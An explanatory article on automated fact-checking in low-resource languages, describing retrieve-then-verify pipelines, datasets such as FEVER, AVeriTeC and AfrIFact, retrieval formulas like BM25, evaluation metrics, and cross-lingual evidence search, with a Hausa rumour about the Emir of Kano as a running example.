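# Automated fact-checking by evidence retrieval and verification in low-resource languages

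## What a retrieve-then-verify pipeline does

Automated fact-checking means using software to check a statement against evidence. Journalists at news organisations, and at dedicated groups such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain, have long done this by hand. The work is slow because checking a single sentence about average earnings can mean searching several sets of statistics. Software can do some of the searching and reading. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, reviewed 199 papers and describe the systems as support for human decisions rather than autonomous judges of truth.

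Most systems work in two stages. A retriever searches a collection of texts, or the web, for evidence about a claim. A verifier then judges whether that evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. Most of the research concerns English. The method is harder to apply in low-resource languages, which have little annotated data, digital text or language technology, even if many people speak them.

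A rumour from northern Nigeria serves as an example. In August 2026, a video of Muhammadu Sanusi II, the Emir of Kano, at Northwest University Kano spread on social media. *Kano Varsity Disowns Viral Video On Emir Sanusi's Academic Performance* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that some users attached text saying the Emir had a "carry-over" (in Nigerian usage, a failed course that a student must retake) and had come to the university to clear it. Suppose that one such post is in Hausa, the main language of Kano, and adds a joke mocking the Emir.

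The first step is claim detection, in which the system separates the statement that evidence could settle from the joke and decides whether the statement is worth a checker's time. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), the plan for an annual competition in fact-checking technology, follows this step with a search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim, since false claims keep coming back in new words. The system also has to restore the statement's context. "He came to clear his carry-over" is useless as a search query without the Emir's name, the university and the date.

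The retriever then searches the collection, which might hold Hausa radio transcripts, English newspapers and years of older stories about the Emir. The useful text is an English press report of 11 August on a statement from the university. A retriever that only matches Hausa words will miss it, unless the post keeps the English word "carry-over".

Evidence selection keeps the few sentences in that report that bear on the claim and drops the rest. One of them explains that the video shows the Emir at a public lecture organised by a law society. Another gives the university's denial of the whole story. The report also warns against circulating defamatory content, which is on topic but is not evidence about the Emir's studies. Given the claim and the selected sentences, the verifier should output Refuted. For the same post on 10 August, before the university had commented, the right output would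 most likely have been Not Enough Information.

### The two stages in symbols

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, define the task with a handful of symbols. Write *c* for the claim, *D* for the collection of texts and *K* for the number of texts the retriever may return. If *s*(*c*, *d*) is the relevance score that the retriever gives to a text *d*, the two stages are:

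- Retrieval: *E* = the *K* texts *d* in *D* with the highest *s*(*c*, *d*).
- Verification: *y* = the most probable label among Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Information (NEI), given *c* and *E*.

The collection affects the verdict only through *E*. If *K* is 5, a decisive text that the retriever ranks sixth has no effect on the verdict. Raising *K* includes that text, but also adds more irrelevant text for the verifier to process.

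Evidence selection comes between retrieval and verification, and authors differ on whether it is a separate step. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) treat it as one in *AfrIFact*, a dataset in ten African languages and English. The two-stage description includes it in retrieval, where the retriever finds documents and then ranks the sentences inside them. Some recent systems do not keep retrieval and verification in a fixed order. For example, Usmanova and colleagues mention FIRE, which runs further searches when the verifier's confidence is low.

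Verification is close to textual entailment, an older problem in language research, which is to decide whether one passage implies or contradicts another. In textual entailment the passage is supplied, but a fact-checking system has to find it, and the claim may not contain the words that would lead there. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes it, but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii.

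### What the labels mean

All three labels describe how a claim relates to some evidence. Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because they checked claims against Wikipedia alone and did not think it was the only source worth consulting. Their annotators had to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it.

That rule sets a stricter standard for Refuted than everyday reasoning does. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, so most people would call the claim "Shakira is Canadian" false. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose NEI, since a person can hold two citizenships. Refuting the claim would require more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

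Working fact-checkers often call a claim false when they find no evidence for it. In *Fabricated Newspaper Front Page Falsely Claims Nigerian President Bola Tinubu Promised Petrol* (2026), published by allAfrica, Africa Check examined a graphic in which the president promises petrol at 200 naira a litre. The checkers found no evidence that the newspaper exists or that Tinubu made the promise, and they called the claim false in their headline. Under the Shakira rule, a verifier that had only this lack of evidence should output NEI for the promise itself.

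NEI also has two meanings, and the difference matters when a system runs on a real collection. The FEVER annotators used it when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, but a verifier can only use it to mean that nothing in *E* does. A verifier can therefore correctly return NEI for a claim that is Refuted with respect to the whole collection, if the retriever returned the wrong texts.

The verdict labels don't indicate motive. Misinformation is false information passed on without intent to deceive, while disinformation is spread in order to deceive. The CheckThat! organisers aim at both, but the verifier receives only a claim and some texts, which don't show what the poster believed. Whoever first wrote about the Emir's carry-over may have made it up, and a cousin who forwarded it may have thought it was true, but the pipeline returns the same verdict for both posts. A Refuted label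 is therefore not an accusation of lying.

### Three datasets that fixed the task

Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, defined the task as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context. From 221 statements already checked by journalists at PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4, they kept 106. They excluded predictions, statements about causes, and statements that depended on data not available online. They used five grades of verdict, from True to False, because journalists' findings often fall between the two. They also proposed dividing the work into stages: extract the statement, turn it into questions, find the answers, and use them to reach a verdict. The 106 examples were too few to train much of a system, but the outline is still used.

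FEVER is a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, wrote short claims from them, and then altered the claims by negating them, swapping one name for another, or making them broader or narrower. Other annotators, who did not know the source sentence, labelled each claim and marked the sentences that decided the label. For 16.82% of claims, the evidence had to combine several sentences. FEVER gave researchers three standard labels, a fixed collection to search, and a record of which sentences count as correct evidence. Many datasets in other languages have copied this design, partly because it requires only a Wikipedia in the language and some annotators.

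Its weakness is that no one actually made most of these claims. They average 9.4 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they come from the same encyclopedia that the system then searches. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) instead uses 4,568 claims that people really made, drawn from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations, with evidence from the open web. One annotator rewrote each claim to make sense on its own. A second broke the check into questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool that showed only pages published before the claim. A third saw only the questions and answers and gave a verdict. If it differed from the second annotator's verdict, the claim went through the process again with new annotators, and a second disagreement removed it from the dataset.

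AVeriTeC also has a fourth label, for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. It covers claims on which sources legitimately disagree, and claims that are accurate but mislead by leaving something out. Under a three-label scheme, an accurate but misleading claim would have to count as Supported.

### What "low-resource" measures

The term "low-resource" has no agreed threshold. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found little consensus and several interacting factors behind it. Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, argues more bluntly that researchers apply it to almost any language other than English, including languages with millions of speakers whose texts are available to collect. *High-Resource Methodological Bias in Low-Resource Investigations* (2022) uses no cut-off and compares languages by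 how much written data is available for each, which is probably the most workable approach.

A verifier learns from claims labelled with a verdict and evidence, so the number of these claims is the most telling measure of a language's resources for fact-checking. FEVER has 145,449 training claims in English. In *SemViQA*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a system on a dataset of 37,967 claims in Vietnamese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. They call Vietnamese low-resource, which it is compared with English. AfrIFact has 2,328 training claims across eleven languages, including Hausa, Wolof and Yoruba, or a little over 200 for each.

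AfrIFact's training set is small partly because Azime and colleagues had limited money and put 14,828 of the 18,256 claims into the test set. A pipeline also needs documents to retrieve, as well as labelled claims. For the health half of AfrIFact, they used translations of English articles from the World Health Organization because structured health documents in the African languages were lacking. A Hausa verifier with 50,000 training claims would still have trouble with a medical rumour if nobody had published the answer in Hausa.

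The preferred term in *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) is "low-resourced", because it describes a state that a language can leave. The paper gives Arabic as an example of a language that has done so.

### The models inside the two stages

The oldest retrievers use lexical retrieval, which ranks texts by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight, so "Sanusi" counts for more than "university". Dense retrieval instead compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever computes an embedding for the claim and for every text in the collection, then ranks the texts by how close their embeddings are to the claim's, usually measured as the cosine of the angle between them. In principle, "failed course" and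 "carry-over" can have similar embeddings even though they share no words.

The two main kinds of verifier are encoder models and large language models (LLMs). An encoder model is a compact language model that takes in text and outputs a label or an embedding. The usual example is XLM-R, a model trained on text in many languages. Its large version has about 560 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and takes at most 512 tokens at a time. An LLM generates text. A user can give it the claim, the evidence and an instruction to answer with one of three labels, with or without a few solved examples. It can produce an answer without task-specific training.

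Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task. An encoder must be fine-tuned before it can output verdicts. For an LLM, fine-tuning is optional, and updating all the parameters is expensive, so researchers with small budgets often use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned AfriqueQwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model for African languages, this way. Much of the published testing in low-resource languages has used models of about that size or smaller, and a score from such a test applies only to that model on that date and does not show what software in general can do in Hausa or Vietnamese.

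### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of claims that get the right verdict. It overstates a verifier's ability when one verdict dominates. Journalists mostly pick doubtful claims to check, so 62.0% of the AVeriTeC test claims are Refuted, and a program that always answers "Refuted" gets that score without reading anything. On the AVeriTeC development set, where 61.0% of claims are Refuted, *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 53.2% accuracy for the LLM GPT-4o with no evidence, which is worse than always answering "Refuted". The same model reached 72.4% inside InFact, a system that supplied evidence.

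A program that gives every claim the same verdict can have high accuracy, but its macro-F1 will be low. For each label, precision is the share of claims given that label that were labeled correctly, and recall is the share of claims that should have the label and were given it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. The always-Refuted program has precision 0.62 and recall 1 on Refuted, so its F1 is about 0.77 on that label and 0 on the other three. Its macro-F1 is therefore about 0.19, while its accuracy is 0.62. Usmanova and colleagues warn that the two measures can differ by up to 20 points for one model when the labels are unbalanced, and here they differ by about 43.

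The usual measure for retrievers is nDCG@k, normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first *k* results, which is higher when relevant texts are nearer the top. Each relevant text at rank *i* in those results adds 1 / log₂(*i* + 1) to a sum, which is then divided by the highest sum that any ordering could give. If a claim has one relevant text, the score is 1 when that text is first, 0.63 when second, 0.5 when third, about 0.29 when tenth, and 0 when outside the first *k*. Azime and colleagues use nDCG@10 for finding documents and nDCG@3 for finding sentences within a document.

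Strict accuracy, unlike either of those scores, shows whether a verdict rests on the right evidence. It is the share of claims for which both the verdict and the selected evidence match the annotators'. The first FEVER pipeline, which used a 2016 neural network called the decomposable attention model as its verifier, got 50.91% of verdicts right, but only 31.87% when the evidence also had to be correct.

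Exact matching doesn't work on the open web, because many pages can prove the same point. The AVeriTeC competitions therefore count a verdict only if its evidence is similar enough to the annotators' evidence to score above a threshold. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that year's switch from a formula that compared wording to an LLM that compares facts. The switch changed the rankings. In the results that *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reprints, the organisers' baseline has the best score on the old measure, 0.50, but ties for the worst on the new one, with 0.20 against the winner's 0.33. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report 0.5455 for the winner of a later contest with the same kind of conditional score. The two winners' scores can't be compared, because the later contest's claims combine pictures with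 text.

### How the errors combine

Two stages that each look good can make a noticeably weaker whole. ViWikiFC, a Vietnamese dataset in the style of FEVER, has 2,091 test claims. On these SemViQA, with encoder models of the XLM-R family, picks the right evidence for 95.31% and the right verdict for 83.88%. If errors in one stage had nothing to do with errors in the other, both would be right for 0.9531 × 0.8388, or about 79.9% of claims. Tran and colleagues measured a strict accuracy of 80.82%. Those three percentages are enough to recover the counts:

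| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence right** | 1,690 | 303 |
| **Evidence wrong** | 64 | 34 |

The near match with 79.9% is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because with stage scores this high, strict accuracy had to be between 79.19% and 83.88% however the errors were related. In the table, the verdict is correct 85% of the time with the right evidence and 65% of the time with the wrong evidence. The right evidence therefore helps, but the verifier is right surprisingly often without it, perhaps because a neighbouring sentence contained the same fact or the wording of the claim revealed the answer. Ordinary accuracy counts the 64 correct verdicts reached with the wrong evidence, even though the cited sentence does not settle the claim.

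Of the 401 claims that fail the strict test, 303 had the right evidence, so the verifier is the weak part of this system. This is in large part because the test supplies the passage of roughly 512 tokens from which the evidence comes. When the retriever has to search a large collection, retrieval is usually the weaker part. In the first FEVER pipeline, the five top-ranked documents contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the claims that needed any, and this fell to 44.22% after the system cut those documents down to five sentences. A perfect verifier working from those sentences would have reached at most 62.81% accuracy. That retriever relied on simple word counting, but later work shows the same pattern. Usmanova and colleagues, whose 2026 comparison ranges from word counting to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, replaced the retrieved texts with the annotators' own evidence, and accuracy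 rose by 14 to 22 points depending on the model.

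## Finding evidence in the claim's own language

The simplest search keeps to one language, for example by looking for evidence about a Hausa claim in a collection of Hausa texts. The retriever can compare the claim and the texts directly, either by their words or by their embeddings. Researchers developed both methods largely on English, and each depends on things that many other languages lack.

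### Ranking by shared words

TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency) gives every word in a text a weight:

- weight = *f* × ln(*N* / *n*)

The word occurs *f* times in the text, and *n* of the *N* texts in the collection contain it. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero, because ln 1 = 0. The simplest ranking method adds up the weights of the claim's words in each text. Usmanova and colleagues use the more common method, which treats the weights as a list of numbers and compares the claim's list with each text's list by cosine similarity.

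BM25 starts from the same idea and corrects two faults. A report that names the Emir of Kano twelve times is not twelve times as relevant as one that names him once, so each repetition should count for less. A long text also contains more of every word, so length should count against it. For a claim *c* and a text *d*, the score is a sum over the words of the claim:

- BM25(*c*, *d*) = sum of IDF × *f* × (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × length of *d* / average length))
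- IDF = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score. However often the word occurs, its IDF is never multiplied by more than *k*₁ + 1. The constant *b* sets how strongly the score is corrected for document length, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). *Vietnamese Legal Information Retrieval in Question-Answering System* (2024) reports *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.65 after tuning on legal texts.

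This example uses those values and an invented collection of 10,000 English news reports, averaging 400 words each. It reduces the claim about the Emir to three words: "Sanusi" (in 50 reports), "carry-over" (in 5) and "university" (in 1,000).

| Report | Words | "Sanusi" | "carry-over" | "university" | TF-IDF sum | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The university's denial | 200 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 32.7 | 22.5 |
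| Long profile of the Emir | 800 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 68.2 | 12.5 |
| Story about university fees | 200 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| A denial in other words | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain TF-IDF sum ranks the profile highest because the profile keeps repeating the name. BM25 multiplies the weight of "Sanusi" in the profile by 1.89 instead of 12, which puts the denial on top. The last report might say that the ruler of Kano never failed a course at that school. This refutes the claim as well as the first report does, but both formulas give it a score of zero.

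Usmanova and colleagues found that TF-IDF with cosine similarity put more of the relevant texts in its top five than BM25 did on four English datasets, though the difference was tiny on one. They suspect that BM25's length correction, with *b* at 0.75, pushed down long but relevant passages.

### Ranking by meaning, and re-ranking

Dense retrieval can find the last report in the table. It compares the claim's embedding *u* with the text's embedding *v*:

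- cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, the claim might be (0.6, 0.8), the reworded denial (0.8, 0.6) and the story about fees (1, 0). The denial's cosine with the claim would be 0.96 and the story's would be 0.6, so the denial would rank higher. The model learns from training pairs where to place texts, moving matching texts together and others apart.

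A bi-encoder embeds the claim and each text separately. It is fast because the embeddings of the whole collection can be computed in advance, but it has to compress each text into one list of numbers without using the claim. A cross-encoder processes the claim and one text together and outputs a relevance score, which is usually more accurate but much too slow for a whole collection. Many systems therefore use a bi-encoder to pick candidates and a cross-encoder to re-rank them, as *Optimizing Legal Document Retrieval in Vietnamese with Semi-Hard Negative Mining* (2025) does. ColBERT, a design between the two, keeps an embedding for every token. For each token of the claim, it finds the closest token in the text, then adds up those similarities.

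A re-ranker can't recover a text that the first search missed, and it can make the order worse. *TRILOGUE* (Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how well retrievers pick evidence sentences from a known news article in English, Russian or Kazakh. BM25 put a correct sentence first for 74.3% of English claims and 54.9% of Kazakh ones. When a fine-tuned encoder re-ranked BM25's top five, those figures fell to 66.5% and 51.0%. The re-ranker's scores varied by around ten points between training runs, so the averages are weak evidence of what a well-trained one could do.

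### When the words don't match

Both formulas require text that has been correctly split into words. Written Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so a program that splits at spaces counts "sinh" as a word shared by "sinh viên" (student) and "vệ sinh" (hygiene). Vietnamese systems usually run a segmenter first, which joins the syllables of each word. Dense retrieval can also fail when word boundaries are unmarked. *What are the limits of cross-lingual dense passage retrieval for low-resource languages?* (2024) tested mBERT, an early multilingual encoder, on unsegmented Khmer. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, turned each unbroken stretch of writing into a single "unknown" token, so the sentence's content was lost before it reached the model.

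Other languages put spaces between words but pack a lot of grammar into each word. In Swahili, "mtoto" means "child" and "watoto" means "children", but BM25 treats them as unrelated strings. Search software handles this with an analyzer, a set of rules written for one language that strips endings and drops common words. Lucene, the open-source library behind much search software, had analyzers for 42 languages in 2022 but none for Swahili. In *Better Than Whitespace*, Ogundepo, Zhang and Lin (2022) tested whether a missing analyzer could be replaced by mBERT's tokenizer, which splits words into smaller pieces that different forms may share. They ran BM25 on native speakers' questions, searching Wikipedia in the same language. They measured the results by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result.

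| Language | Split at spaces | Language's own analyzer | mBERT pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 0.159 | 0.284 | 0.264 |
| Swahili | 0.389 | none | 0.420 |
| Telugu | 0.343 | 0.528 | 0.067 |
| Thai | 0.191 | 0.401 | 0.006 |

mBERT's tokenizer helped a little for Swahili and hurt a lot for Telugu. Ogundepo and colleagues found that it did worse, relative to the analyzers, in languages with smaller Wikipedias, and mBERT learned its vocabulary from Wikipedia. The size of the Wikipedia is probably not the only cause, because they used the "uncased" version, which removes combining marks as well as capitalization, and Telugu and Thai write many of their vowels as combining marks.

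Marks cause trouble in Yorùbá too. People often type without them, and then ọwọ́ ("hand"), ọwọ̀ ("broom"), ọ̀wọ̀ ("respect") and owó ("money") all become "owo". *Yo-ByT5* (2026) cites a count over about a million Yorùbá words in which 85% of words carried marks, and 32% of the distinct unmarked spellings had at least two valid readings. An unmarked post therefore shares few exact words with a properly marked article. Stripping the marks from both restores the matches but also creates false ones, such as between the words for "hand" and "money". Software can try to restore the marks instead, but *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) cites a 2018 result for Vietnamese in which more than 40% of words came out wrong.

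Even carefully spelled words may not match in a search. Túbòsún (2026), in *Yorùbá in Unicode*, explains that Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, has no single code for ọ or ẹ with a tone mark. Software has to build the letter from parts, and cataloguers who couldn't type it used whatever looked similar. The British Library's record of a 1901 Yorùbá book has a small hook under its vowels where the dot should be, so a search with the correct letters doesn't find it. Converting all text to one standard form merges different encodings of the same letter, but it still treats a hook and a dot as different marks. It also can't match the spellings Túbòsún collected from Facebook, such as "Horlarwahley" for Ọláwálé.

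Speech recognition errors also make evidence harder to find. In the Kazakh part of TRILOGUE, the speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 68%. BM25's top five sentences contained 86.2% of the evidence with clean transcripts of the claims, but 74.3% with Whisper's transcripts. In English, using Whisper's transcripts lowered the share by half a percentage point.

### AfrIFact: two ways of making a dataset

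Embedding models should handle varied wording better, if they were trained on enough text in the language. The supply of text is very uneven across African languages. MADLAD, a large collection of web text, has about 2,400 megabytes for Swahili, 239 for Yorùbá and 5 for Wolof, according to Azime and colleagues. Speaker numbers don't explain the order, since Shona has slightly more text than Yorùbá but only 11 million speakers to Yorùbá's 46 million or so.

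The same shortage shaped AfrIFact, which Azime and colleagues released in April 2026. Its 18,256 claims are in English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yorùbá and isiZulu. For the translated health part, they chose 93 World Health Organization articles, leaving out short-term reports that would soon be out of date. GPT-4.1 wrote questions to steer annotators towards each article's main points. The annotators then wrote three claims that the article supports, three that it refutes and three that it can't settle, and marked whole sentences as evidence. Translators put the resulting 848 claims into the ten African languages. The translated articles match the English ones sentence by sentence, so the evidence marks could be copied across, and native-speaking coordinators checked them.

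For the culture-and-news part, native speakers worked in their own language throughout. They used Wikipedia articles on local leaders, food, history and similar topics, and added news reports where Wikipedia had too little. They selected evidence in a document and wrote two claims of each kind from it. Three annotators labelled every claim in both parts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was between 0.74 and 0.82 for health and averaged about 0.83 for culture and news. Agreement on Refuted claims in the culture-and-news part varied by language, with a kappa of 0.99 in Shona and 0.67 in Igbo.

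In the evidence-extraction experiment, the retriever received a claim and its source document and ranked the document's sentences. The scores are nDCG@3, and "African" is the average over the ten languages.

| Retriever | Health, English | Health, African | Culture and news, English | Culture and news, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.781 | 0.381 | 0.751 | **0.542** |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.770 | 0.398 | 0.725 | 0.504 |
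| AfriE5-Large-instruct | 0.742 | **0.407** | 0.701 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.782 | 0.343 | 0.747 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | **0.788** | 0.355 | 0.752 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.785 | 0.370 | **0.759** | 0.508 |

Increasing Qwen3-Embedding from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its average score across African languages by 0.027 on health and 0.015 on culture and news. AfriE5, which is adapted to African languages, beat the largest Qwen model on both despite being much smaller. Training on the right languages seems to matter more than size, at least within this range.

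The health column is more puzzling because every language has the same articles and claims. BM25 needs no training data, so a shortage of Hausa or Twi text can't explain why its score halves. Translation is the likelier cause. The English annotators could see the English sentences as they wrote their claims, and could reuse the wording. In five of the languages, the articles had been translated before the claims were written, and a second translator might choose a different Hausa phrase for the same disease or symptom. A good embedding model should make up for that difference in wording, but these models did so very little, which suggests that they represent the languages poorly.

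Finding the right document is also harder in the African languages. When the search for each health claim covered only articles in the claim's language, multilingual-e5-large-instruct had the highest nDCG@10 both in English (0.629) and on average across the African languages (0.424). Scores dropped much further when the collection mixed all eleven languages.

### Why word matching holds up, and where it fails

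On culture and news, BM25 beat every embedding model in eight of the ten African languages, partly because the annotators wrote each claim from sentences they had just selected, in the same language, about people and places whose names are rare words with a high IDF. The retriever also only had to choose among the sentences of one document. TRILOGUE has a similar bias, since language models generated its dialogues from the articles that hold the evidence. BM25 put the right sentence first slightly more often than an embedding model in all three of its languages. Someone who starts a rumour has usually not read the article that refutes it, so BM25's lead may well shrink on real posts.

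The two exceptions were Oromo and Yorùbá. BM25 also scored lowest on Yorùbá in both parts of the dataset, at 0.223 and 0.346. Missing and inconsistent diacritics would produce that result, though Azime and colleagues did not test for it.

Usmanova and colleagues compared retrieval systems in English on claims worded differently from their evidence. They measured overlap as the number of words that claim and evidence share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. It averaged 0.122 for climate claims matched with Wikipedia, and 0.047 for social-media posts about climate matched with scientific abstracts. For the posts, TF-IDF's top five results contained only 8% of the relevant abstracts. The best dense system reached 12%, so embeddings alone are not enough to handle slang and hashtags. On SciFact, where experts wrote claims about biomedical findings, TF-IDF reached 22%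 and the winner of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition reached 73%. Searches on SciFact tended to fail when a claim used a synonym that the abstract didn't contain.

On AVeriTeC itself, the order reversed, with TF-IDF at 12.6% and the two competition systems below 8%. This may be partly because the test used the competition's older scoring formula, which compares wording, as TF-IDF does.

The best evidence against relying on word matching in a low-resource language comes from Amharic. In *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025), BM25 reached an MRR of 0.657 over the first ten results, a bi-encoder built on an Amharic language model reached 0.775, and a ColBERT version of it reached 0.843. But on AfrIFact's Amharic culture and news text, BM25 narrowly beat the multilingual models, 0.628 to 0.619. Although the tests differ in more than the models, together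 they suggest that BM25 often wins because the competing models have had little training in the language. Training a retriever for that language can remove the advantage.

Until then, a common compromise is a hybrid that adds the two kinds of score. *ViFactCheck* (2024) tested hybrids of BM25 and an embedding model on Vietnamese news, and Tran and colleagues use TF-IDF for simple Vietnamese claims and a neural model for harder ones. Mixing can also make results worse. When Ogundepo and colleagues gave equal weight to rankings from the analyzer and from mBERT's pieces, the score for Finnish rose from 0.284 to 0.305, but the score for Telugu fell from 0.528 to 0.272. A developer needs at least a small set of test claims in the language to know whether mixing will help.

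### Building a news store: FarFetched

All of these retrievers need a store of evidence to search. *FarFetched* (Papadopoulos, Metropoulou and colleagues, 2024) builds one for Greek from ordinary news. The system is dated because its news stops in 2021 and its verifier is a fine-tuned XLM-R, but the method is still instructive.

A crawler collected 13,236 articles from two popular Greek news sites and stored 31,358 passages from them. An entity linker then matched the names in each passage to entries in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. This partly solves the word-form problem, because a Greek name changes its ending with its role in the sentence but its Wikidata number stays the same. For a new claim, the system finds the entities and looks for passages that connect them. If it finds none, it looks for any passage that mentions one of them. It ranks the passages by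 cosine similarity and sends only the best to the verifier.

The cosine step matters because a passage can share names with a claim without being relevant to it. For a claim that Denmark and Austria want more European Union aid for refugees, one passage reported the two countries' position and scored 0.85. Another listed both countries among the places that travellers with forged papers were trying to reach, and scored 0.23. To get usable Greek embeddings, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained XLM-R to place Greek sentences near the embeddings of their English translations. Training took 28 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the resulting model was only slightly better than the best multilingual model then available.

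No Greek test set existed, so they translated 150 FEVER claims by hand and the matching Wikipedia pages by machine. The system got 73% of verdicts right, but it searched only the pages cited as evidence, which is far easier than searching all of Wikipedia. When it answered Not Enough Information, it was right only 36% of the time, partly because the entity linker missed names in the machine-translated text.

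The system also treats everything in its store as equally reliable. One test claim was about Apple competing with Netflix, and an article about Apple's spending on original programmes supported it with a probability of 0.967. Then the crawler added an interview in which an Apple spokesman denied that the company aimed to compete with Netflix. The denial was closer to the claim, with a similarity of 0.7134 against 0.7107, so it replaced the article as evidence, and the verdict changed to a contradiction with a probability of 0.982. The system could not distinguish a company's statement about itself from a report, and it ignored dates.

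## Finding evidence and earlier fact-checks in other languages

The press report that refutes the Hausa rumour about the Emir of Kano is in English, so a search limited to Hausa texts can't find it. Many languages have this problem. *UrduFactCheck* (Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) puts Urdu's share of online content below 0.5%, although about 232 million people speak it. For a Wolof claim about Senegal, the nearest newspaper report may be in French rather than English. Cross-lingual retrieval means finding evidence in a different language from the claim.

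### Three routes between languages

A system can translate the claim, translate the collection, or compare the two without translating either.

Translating the claim takes the least work. The system translates the Hausa post into English, sends it to an ordinary search engine, and ranks the results as it would for any English claim. This works even on the open web, which nobody could translate in advance. But posts are short, so the translator has little context. If it renders a Hausa idiom for failing a course word by word, the query will contain English words that no newspaper used. Names from languages written in other scripts, such as Urdu or Amharic, can also have several English spellings, and the translator has to pick one.

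The system can translate the whole collection into one language, usually English, before any claim arrives. It then translates each claim as well and searches with an English retriever. Whole articles give the translator more context, but there is more to translate as the collection grows. Translation can also remove information in the original language. *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Bengali claim that becomes "Educational institutions are reopening from January 18". The English sentence could be about any country, while the Bengali one is probably about Bangladesh.

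The remaining approach uses a multilingual model to embed claims and texts in one shared space, where a Hausa sentence and its English translation should lie close together. This avoids translation, but the model must have learned both languages. The multilingual models that Pikuliak and colleagues tested had no training in Sinhala or Tagalog and did poorly on both. Two sentences that differ only in a name can also have very similar embeddings.

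None of these routes helps if no source in the collection covered the event. In *CONCRETE*, Huang, Zhai and Ji (2022) examined 50 errors made by a cross-lingual system and found that missing evidence was the most common cause. Most of the affected claims were about a single country. One, in Norwegian, was that a husband with three wives got three apartments in Sweden.

### Early systems

*Multilingual Evidence Retrieval and Fact Verification to Combat Global Disinformation: The Power of Polyglotism* (Roberts, 2020) was apparently the first paper to propose checking claims in languages with little evidence by searching in languages with much more. English Wikipedia then had more than six million articles, while Romanian Wikipedia had about 400,000. The system identified the names in a claim, retrieved seven English pages and one Romanian page, and used mBERT to select sentences and give a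 verdict.

Roberts tested only the verifier across languages, on 20 FEVER claims and their evidence, translated by hand. The search never started from a Romanian claim, because the program that picked out the names could only parse English. The verifier's accuracy was 95% when claim and evidence were both in English and 85% when both were in Romanian. When they were in different languages, which is the case that matters for finding evidence in other languages, it was 50% or 65%, depending on the direction. Another version of the system was trained on Romanian sentences only as examples of irrelevant text. It scored 25% and 0% on the mixed pairs, probably because it had learned to label anything in Romanian Not Enough Information.

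CONCRETE took the shared-space route two years later. The obstacle was training data. Existing multilingual retrievers such as mDPR had learned from questions, and no dataset paired claims with evidence in other languages. Huang and colleagues made their own pairs from news headlines, which often read like claims. They called the method the cross-lingual inverse cloze task. In a cloze test, a reader uses the surrounding text to fill a gap. The inverse task supplies the missing piece and asks which text it came from. Training goes as follows:

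1. Take a passage *p* of at most 100 tokens from a BBC article, together with the article's headline.
2. Translate the headline into a randomly chosen language. One time in seven, leave it untranslated, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid evidence in the claim's own language.
3. Embed the resulting headline *t* and every passage in the batch, which is the group of examples that the model processes together.
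4. Adjust the model to raise the probability of the right passage:

- P(*p* | *t*) = exp(*s*(*t*, *p*)) / sum of exp(*s*(*t*, *q*)) over all passages *q* in the batch

Here *s* is the dot product of the two embeddings. The other passages in the batch serve as wrong answers, so nobody has to label anything.

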